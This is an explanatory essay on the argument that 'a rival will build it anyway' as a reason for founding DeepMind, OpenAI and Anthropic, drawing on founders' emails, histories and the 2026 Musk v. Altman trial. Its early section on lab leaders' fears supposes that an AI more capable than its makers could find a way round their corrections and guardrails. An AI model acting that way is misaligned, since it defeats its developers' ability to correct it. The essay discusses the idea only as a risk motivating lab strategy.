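# "A rival will build it anyway" as a reason for founding frontier AI labs

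## The labs, the race and the form of the argument

The founders of several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) believed that somebody would build powerful AI whether or not they did, and they did not trust whoever was ahead at the time, so they set out to build it too. OpenAI began this way in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and other labs have since given similar reasons. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the period, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) called it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to create it.

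### Frontier labs and the fear of losing control

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model is a computer program that learns most of its abilities in training, from very large amounts of data and by trial and error, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs.

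Their shared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, refers to "most economically valuable" work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said AGI should have all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had.

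Hassabis told Perrigo that he had two main fears. One is misuse, where a criminal or a hostile state uses a system to do harm. The other is that people lose control of the system itself. Developers train a model towards results rather than writing out its goals, so it can end up pursuing something slightly different from what they meant. They notice and correct this in a weak system, but a system more capable than its makers might find a way round the correction. In April 2026, Hassabis told Abram in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO* that it was incredibly hard to specify the goals clearly enough and leave the system no way to circumvent its guardrails.

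Nobody knows how large this danger is. Hassabis pointed out to Perrigo that winners of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, disagree about it. The founders' argument has force only if disaster is possible but not certain, so that a careful developer might succeed and a careless one fail. If the danger were zero or disaster were certain, safety would not depend on who reached AGI first.

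### DeepMind and the hope for a single project

DeepMind had no rival to fear when it started. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded it in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), dates the official founding to 15 November 2010 and says the mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Almost no investors were interested. Peter Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first roughly £2 million. Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, said there was no plan B if Thiel had refused.

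If Hassabis's later account is right, the founders wanted to build AGI mostly for its benefits. He told Perrigo that AGI could be the most beneficial technology ever invented, if people build it responsibly, and that he would be very worried about society if nothing like it were on the way. But safety was also part of the pitch from early on. According to Metz and colleagues, the three founders believed that they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology the founders considered risky, since the aim was to mitigate the downsides, not to pause the technology.

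People do not always act for the reasons they state. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto scientist behind much of modern AI, once told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The exchange appears in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind quoted at length in a LessWrong *Book review*. An argument can be sound even when the person making it has other motives, so the argument and the motives should be examined separately.

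In a passage that the *Book review* reproduces, Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought the safest way to build AGI was through a "singleton", a single team without competitors. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre. Hassabis gave Abram a gentler version. In his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together as physicists do at CERN, the particle laboratory shared by many countries, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken a decade or even two longer. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would have delivered many of the benefits. He said that what happened instead was "not the way I dreamed about".

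These plans are rather different, because CERN answers to governments, while a hidden team assembled by Hassabis would answer, at least at first, to him. Both accounts are recollections recorded after the race had begun. Both plans depended on nobody else setting up a serious competitor, which DeepMind had no power to prevent.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind faced competition before OpenAI existed. In late 2012, Hinton and two graduate students auctioned themselves. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million while the Chinese company Baidu was still bidding. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, he now decided he had to sell.

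Hodson disputes the need, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby's account, as the *Book review* summarises it, is closer to the New York Times version: Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, Hassabis disliked fundraising, and Google could credibly promise computing power. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis, who turned down Hodson's requests for an interview. That makes the shortage of money and computers the better-supported explanation, though it is also the one most flattering to the seller.

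Google completed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for about $650 million by most accounts. The founders had reportedly insisted that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues write that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more but would not accept these conditions. Musk also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk did not have enough computing power.

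Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board. The terms sound strong, but the evidence for the agreement is thin because Hodson relied on anonymous sources and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it. One of those sources also said that all three founders were on the board, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "independent".

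The military condition did not last. Google now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to armed forces such as those of the United States and Israel, as Perrigo pointed out to Hassabis in 2025. Early that year Google also removed the ban on military use from its published AI principles. Hassabis defended the removal in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) by saying that the company's values had not changed. The reasons he gave Perrigo were a more dangerous world and the spread of freely available models. Those may be good reasons, but Google still set aside a promise that had helped decide which company got DeepMind.

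The board helped to produce the first rival. It first met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who later sat on OpenAI's board, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December. Hassabis was furious, and in the passage that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that the guests had used what they heard to "double-cross" him.

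### Why outsiders saw one dominant company

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, ran a second research group, Google Brain, in California, and employed Hinton and his former student Ilya Sutskever. To a newcomer, Google seemed to have most of the best people and a nearly unlimited budget. Musk described this imbalance in emails that became public partly through his lawsuit against Altman and partly through OpenAI's blog posts. A LessWrong user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". In February 2016, in a partly redacted email, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to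 rule the world philosophy".

Google was ahead, but it did not have a monopoly. Microsoft and Baidu had both bid tens of millions of dollars for Hinton's group. A salary list that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk that same February includes a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year to one researcher. Musk's email is good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared, but weaker evidence of DeepMind's actual progress. Musk feared much the same outcome that Hassabis hoped for, in which one team reaches AGI alone.

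### Who left which lab

Most founders of the later labs had worked at or invested in an earlier one. Musk had invested in DeepMind before he co-founded OpenAI, and Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, left with colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Suleyman went from DeepMind to co-found Inflection, a chatbot company, and then to run AI at Microsoft. Musk, who had quit OpenAI in 2018, was starting another AI company, xAI, by July 2023, according to Fortune. Sutskever later left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

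The "rival" in the argument is usually a company the new lab's founders already know. It is often a former employer, a company they once invested in or one whose founder they have met.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. We would build it better than the rival who would otherwise lead.
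4. Our joining does not do more harm than our better conduct prevents.

If all four are true, founding the lab leaves the world safer than staying out. Founders usually state only the first three. For example, Altman proposed in a May 2015 email to Musk that if nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first, but he didn't discuss how Google might respond.

The argument claims that somebody will build AGI, but much of the dispute is about when. If Hassabis is right that another ten or twenty years of careful work would have been worth having, then a new lab that shortens that time does damage even if AGI was inevitable. People also disagree about whether a race was bound to happen. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was, but the *Book review* questions this, noting that states more hostile to each other than today's United States and China agreed on nuclear treaties.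 The premise also becomes truer as people act on it. DeepMind's founders had no serious competitor to point to in 2010, but OpenAI's founders could point to DeepMind, and Anthropic's could point to both.

Two separate worries support the claim that the builder matters. One is that a single company could rule everyone else, which was Musk's complaint about DeepMind. The other is that people could lose control of AI by accident. A second lab is a natural remedy for concentrated power but a doubtful one for accidents, because every extra lab is another place where an accident can happen. The builder's identity also matters more if the first lab to reach AGI pulls permanently ahead. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he does not believe this. Even if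 the algorithms improved that quickly, he argued, somebody would still have to build the data centres and power supply and fit the systems into institutions one by one. If he is right, several labs could stay level for years. Safety would then depend on the most careless lab as well as the most careful, and one good lab would make less difference.

Good intentions are poor evidence that a lab will build AI better than its rivals, because the rivals had them too. Mallaby said at the same event that every early lab began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity. He thinks Hassabis was sincere, and most of the others probably were too. DeepMind's history suggests that founders' sincerity is easier to judge than how their lab will behave once it has an owner, a payroll and competitors.

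The remaining claim, about joining, depends on how others respond, not on the founder's character. A new lab may bid for scarce researchers, push the leader to shorten its testing, or become the rival that the next founder cites as a reason to start another. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Higher salaries are not dangerous, but they show that a leader with far greater resources noticed a newcomer immediately, and a leader that competes on pay may also compete on speed. A lab could be more careful than its rival in every respect and still leave the world worse off if its arrival made the rival careless enough.

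People sometimes confuse this argument with an older excuse, that one's own participation makes no difference. An engineer might use that excuse to take a job at an arms factory, reasoning that the next applicant would do the work just as well. Mallaby considered a similar defence of Hassabis, that staying is perhaps legitimate because leaving for a professorship at Princeton would not improve matters. This may justify staying in a crowded field, but it cannot justify founding a lab as a safety measure, because that requires the lab to make AI safer than it would otherwise be.

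The founders accept that they cannot stop the technology, but claim that they can make a large difference to how it arrives. This is more ambitious than the excuse that staying out would change nothing. A critic can defeat that excuse by showing that staying out would have changed something, but defeating the founders' argument requires showing that the change they made was, on balance, for the worse. The founders' claim also exposes them to more criticism, because a founder who claims enough influence to improve how AGI turns out cannot plead insignificance when asked whether the same lab also brought it closer.

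## OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

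OpenAI released some of the founders' emails in March and December 2024, while it was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and had a strong incentive to pick ones that embarrassed him. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* marks these emails, and the rest come from court filings. Several messages are partly redacted, and the founders also talked by phone. The emails are therefore good evidence of what the founders wrote to each other, but a topic's absence from them is weak evidence that the founders didn't discuss it.

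### Why Altman thought nobody could stop AI

Altman gave no reasons for "almost definitely not" at the time. Eight years later, in May 2023, he, Brockman and Sutskever gave some in a post titled *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the benefits of superintelligence were tremendous, that the cost of building it fell every year, that the number of people building it was rising rapidly, and that it was part of the path technology was already on. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

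Some of these reasons were weaker in 2015, when there were few serious builders. OpenAI is itself one reason there were more by 2023. The point about falling costs also seems to conflict with what OpenAI learned in between, that keeping up with the leaders takes more money every year. Both can be true, because repeating last year's work gets cheaper even as getting ahead of everyone gets more expensive. But in that case only a few very rich organisations can work at the frontier at any one time, and a government that wanted to slow them down could easily identify them.

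In a blog post earlier in 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he proposed that the United States and every other government regulate it. Regulators would monitor companies' progress and fund safety research, and past a certain point they might allow development only on computers with no network connection. Altman thought the technology was probably decades away and that US companies would probably be involved in building it. He also thought US companies' head start was large enough that a little regulation would not give another country the lead. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who would later found Anthropic.

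This doesn't contradict the email, since a government may be able to slow a technology that it cannot stop. But it does make the step from "nobody can stop AI" to "someone other than Google should build it" seem less automatic. If the leaders were a handful of American companies with decades still to go, Altman and Musk could have put their money and influence into regulation instead. Altman meant to do both, and he told Musk that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". In June, though, he put the lab first by suggesting that they hold back a letter on regulation until the lab had got going, a delay that may have done no harm.

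### The June plan and the billion-dollar pledge

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June 2015. The lab would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the "distributed version of the future", which he thought was the safest one. The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the copy from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which omits the names of Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, but the later archive includes them.

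Altman planned to give the researchers a salary and shares in YC's start-ups, so that they could become rich without having any stake in what they were building. He hoped that this would remove some of the conflict between safety and profit. By November the plan for five governors had become a plan for a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to join later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the structure and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

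Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. When OpenAI (2015) launched publicly on 11 December, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

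Most of the pledged money never came. OpenAI (2024) reported in the March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk when it published these figures, but Musk's own lawyer later gave a lower figure for his contribution, about $38 million. The pledge was partly a way to look like a serious competitor. From the beginning, the founders measured the lab against Google's budget, even while telling the public that it had no need to make money.

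Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. They said OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They also wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They did not mention Google or argue that AI was unstoppable.

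That last phrase reads "as is possible safely" in *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), a copy of the press release on the Future of Life Institute's website. The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's own page and from a quotation that a blogger published six days after the launch. It is unclear which wording came first. The difference matters because the main objection to OpenAI's plan was that spreading AI as widely as possible would not be safe.

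### Getting there first and spreading AI widely

The founders claimed both that a better actor than Google should build AGI first and that many people should have AI so that nobody could dominate. They seldom separated these claims, which support each other less than they seem to. Altman's June plan combined both in a single sentence.

Who builds AGI first matters most if the winner pulls far ahead of everyone else. But in that case, one lab has AGI at the critical time, rather than many. If rivals catch up within months, many organisations will have AGI whatever the first one intended, and there is much less reason to hurry to beat Google.

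The founders could answer that they would win first and share afterwards. That answer is consistent, and Altman probably had it in mind in June. But the winner would have overwhelming power for a while and would then have to give it up. Everyone else would have to trust the five governors to do so, although the governors were founding the lab because they would not trust Google in the same position.

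To be a counterweight, OpenAI would only have to stay close enough to Google to prevent it from dominating, which is a more modest aim than winning. But almost any strong competitor could do that, careful or not. Facebook was already paying researchers large salaries, and Baidu had tried to buy Hinton's group. If the problem with Google was its power, these companies were already helping to limit it. OpenAI was a better counterweight only if it would also behave better than they did, so the case for it still depended on the founders' conduct.

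Musk and Altman defended having many AIs in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes. Levy asked whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. If a single AI were a billion times more powerful than anything else, he said, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact-checker the following March, Brockman similarly argued that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one of them in check.

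This reasoning has some force against a would-be dictator, but it assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking, which is not true of every weapon. It also assumes that the AIs are independent of each other. If everybody runs a copy of one lab's system and that system has a hidden fault, the copies share the fault and cannot be relied on to correct one another.

### Scott Alexander's objection

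Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *Should AI Be Open?* on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. It opens with a parable set in 1920, in which a group of elites fears that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys the hemisphere if built slightly wrong. They post the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

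The argument behind the parable compared two imaginary developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, with the best researchers all joining Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI, so openness lets the most careless developer determine how soon that happens.

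Alexander accepted that openness would stop anyone from using sole possession of AI to seize power, but he thought this benefit was large only if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. In a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak AI to vastly superhuman AI within weeks or months, there would be no period in which ordinary people had useful AIs of their own. If people couldn't control such a system, it would not matter much who owned it. He wrote that even a villain in command of a superintelligence would almost be good news, because somebody would at least be controlling it.

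He then addressed the founders' fear of concentrated power. If AI improves slowly, he argued, governments have time to regulate a monopolist or break it up, and competitors have time to overtake it, as Apple and Google overtook Microsoft. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond. That scenario, a hard takeoff, is also the one in which the founders' remedy, publishing the research, is most dangerous.

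This argument is strong but has a gap. A company might gain power over ten years rather than ten weeks, and the government might never intervene because it depended on the company's services or shared its aims. Alexander assumed the state would be willing and able to act. He also thought that rule by one company, or even by Google's co-founder Larry Page, was trivial compared with human extinction. Someone who thinks an accident unlikely, or a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction, will weigh the two risks differently.

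Others took up the question within months. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished between kinds of openness. According to the abstract, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but openness about source code and science could tighten the competition just before advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that a developer could not take precautions and still win. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, defended openness in reply to Alexander and pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would need. If Hibbard was right about the computing, published code would be of little use to a careless amateur but still very useful to Google.

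Alexander objected to publication, which is hardly an argument against founding a careful lab. A group that gathered the best and most cautious researchers and kept its results private would be rather like Dr. Good's team. But his closing worry applies to any such lab. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and he could not see how a careful developer could keep up and stay careful. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation".

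### Sutskever's reply

The objection reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released copy emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. The sender linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and did not dispute it. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and perhaps the medium term. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

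In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted this reply to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The quotation stops just before the unflattering remark about recruitment, which suggests that openness was partly a way to attract researchers who liked to publish, at a time when Google and Facebook could outbid OpenAI for them.

Sutskever's answer deals with Alexander's objection, but it gives up most of the claim about spreading AI widely. Altman had told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Less than a month later, the founders agreed among themselves that this would be true only for a while. On the new reading, OpenAI would keep the technology and share its benefits. Other people might become richer and healthier, but they would have no AIs of their own to set against OpenAI's, so the argument that many AIs keep each other in check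 no longer applied.

Before the launch, the founders had planned to give the board a veto over dangerous releases, so this was not a sudden reversal. They were also partly open about it. In his draft answer to *Wired*, Brockman wrote that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Still, once OpenAI intended to keep its most powerful work private, the argument for founding it depended much more on its being a better owner of that work than Google.

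### The cost of keeping up

In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later, in the email about DeepMind's "one mind" philosophy, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped", so Brockman should pay whatever it took.

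At that stage the founders thought talent was the scarce resource. Sutskever told Musk the same month that powerful ideas came from top people, and that huge computer clusters helped but mattered less. If so, a small lab with the right staff could hope to keep up with Google. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. OpenAI had been training an AI to play the video game *Dota 2*, and Sutskever now reported that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until recently nobody had been able to combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so a rich company could run more experiments than a university but not larger ones. Now it could run larger ones too, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of ten to a hundred.

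In July, he said that OpenAI had 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He said OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, although he thought the world could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he believed would put it far ahead of its competitors.

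Nineteen months earlier Sutskever had signed a text calling for AI to be as evenly distributed as possible, which is close to the opposite of an overwhelming advantage. But his reasoning is easy to follow. If hardware decides who leads, and Google has more than a hundred times as much, a lab that aims only to keep up will probably fall behind. Aiming for a tie is also hard, because a lab trying not to lose to a richer rival will take any lead it can get. From the outside, it looks the same as a lab trying to win.

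That month the founders also began to discuss China as a rival. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about the country's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, in 2018 become a for-profit company that also made hardware, and at some unknown later date become a government project. The next part of his email is blacked out.

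### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its December post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the position of chief executive. OpenAI wrote this as a defendant, so the emails from the time are better evidence, and they partly support its account. Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis and Brockman exchanged messages about his insistence on holding 50% to 60% of the equity. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen his influence would be about 25%.

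Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a message for both of them, titled "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Sutskever wrote that Musk had assured them he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. For instance, Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while telling them that he hated the job.

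Sutskever and Brockman used against Musk the argument he had used against DeepMind. They needed to show only that nothing would stop him from becoming a dictator if he changed his mind once AGI was near. They also rejected his assurance that they could always leave. They thought that once the company was truly on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so a threat to resign would no longer restrain anyone.

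If good intentions are not enough to make Hassabis or Musk safe, they are not enough for Altman, Sutskever or Brockman either. Sutskever and Brockman partly recognized this. In the same email, they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. They asked him whether AGI was his primary motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had influenced their own decisions. The case for OpenAI in 2015 had relied on choosing the right people. Two years later, two of its founders were arguing that even the right people needed a structure that could restrain them. If that is correct, a new lab is better than its rival only to the extent that its structure is better.

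Musk had some grounds for his position. Somebody had to run the company, he had offered terms under which his share of the votes would fall, and he had supplied a large part of the money. But instead of arguing the point, he replied that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and its funding problem was still unsolved.

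### Karpathy's warning and the capped-profit company

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then worked for Musk at Tesla, sent Musk statistics from a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83 papers, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure. Less than an hour later Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The statistics were weak evidence for that, and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

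Karpathy made a better argument that night. Working at the cutting edge was expensive, he wrote, and OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale needed to compete seriously with Google. If it still did its research in the open, it might be making things worse and helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance OpenAI published and apply it with far more computing power. Six months earlier, for example, Sutskever had reported, apparently with pride, that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms in a well-known result in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles.

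If Karpathy was right, an open lab must be big to be a useful counterweight, and a small one may just do free research for the company it opposes. Altman did not discuss in 2015 how Google might respond. Karpathy's argument fills part of that gap, since Google could read the lab's papers and did not have to respond at all.

Karpathy proposed in an email that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". This would have suited Tesla, his employer, and OpenAI did not name him when it quoted the email in March 2024. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could hope to rival Google, and that even then the probability of being a counterweight was small, though not zero. According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work for Tesla. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI also reports that he said Google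 needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

Brockman had answered Musk's prediction of failure with a plan for what he called a major expansion of OpenAI, from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, so that it could compete with Google. In the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to be ready to lose a close race rather than destroy the world.

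OpenAI wrote both wishes into its Charter that April. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It also said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Altman was writing blog posts about regulation in 2015 and could have stayed with advocacy. OpenAI rejected that option for itself in one sentence of the Charter, without explaining why.

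On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, and Musk replied "Sounds good". But on 26 December Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman, copying in Altman, that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "Not 1%". He said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately or should forget it.

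OpenAI has since treated this as a famous mistake. But Musk's estimate was conditional, and OpenAI made the dramatic change he had asked for. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, which explained that the nonprofit had been unable to raise enough and that the new company expected to need many billions of dollars in the coming years. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit.

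The founders tried to keep what had made OpenAI different. OpenAI said publicly that the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the board could hold shares, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Google's shareholders had accepted no such limits. But a cap on returns of 100 times the investment is very high, and an investor who has not yet reached it wants growth as much as any other investor.

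Altman had told Levy in 2015 that OpenAI could concentrate on what was best for humanity because it was not a for-profit company like Google. A little over three years later, it had a for-profit arm, was discussing a further investment of several billion dollars, and expected to publish less. The founders had a sensible reason at each stage, usually competition with Google. To have any chance of catching Google, they gave up or weakened several of the features meant to make OpenAI a better builder. That left the legal structure and the founders' judgement. It is hard to tell from the documents of 2019 whether these were enough, because nothing had yet tested the structure.

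### What Musk and Altman told the court

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from it. Musk and Altman both testified about why they had started the lab.

Musk told the jury that he decided a nonprofit was necessary after conversations with Larry Page. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that he said Google led the field through DeepMind and that he did not feel it was sufficiently alarmed about the risks. He said he did not want "a Terminator outcome" and would have founded a nonprofit with or without Altman and Brockman. This is only Musk's side of the disagreement. He attributed his distrust of Google to its carelessness, whereas in their 2015 and 2016 emails he and Altman wrote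 mostly about Google's lead and the concentration of power.

Altman gave the other reason, testifying that "part of the reason we started OpenAI" was that the founders didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). This testimony also suited the defence, which argued that Musk had sued because he could not have control himself.

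In some respects, each man's early emails fit the other's testimony better than his own. Altman's message of May 2015 is about reaching advanced AI before Google. Musk wrote in an April 2016 note to his chief of staff that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. Probably both men held both views from the start and, ten years later, each remembered the one that helped his case.

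Musk's testimony about money complicated his lawyers' claim that the defendants "stole a charity". He said he had favoured adding a small for-profit arm to the nonprofit, but objected to its taking most of the value. As Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026), he admitted that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but said new shareholders would have diluted his control over time. OpenAI said he had given no assurance that this would happen. Its lawyer also questioned him about his 2015 emails on setting up an ordinary company, and Musk complained that the questions were designed to trick him.

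OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring with the counterweight argument. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), they told the court that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind. By then investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so it had become a counterweight. Musk maintained that it had done so by turning into a different organisation from the one he had funded.

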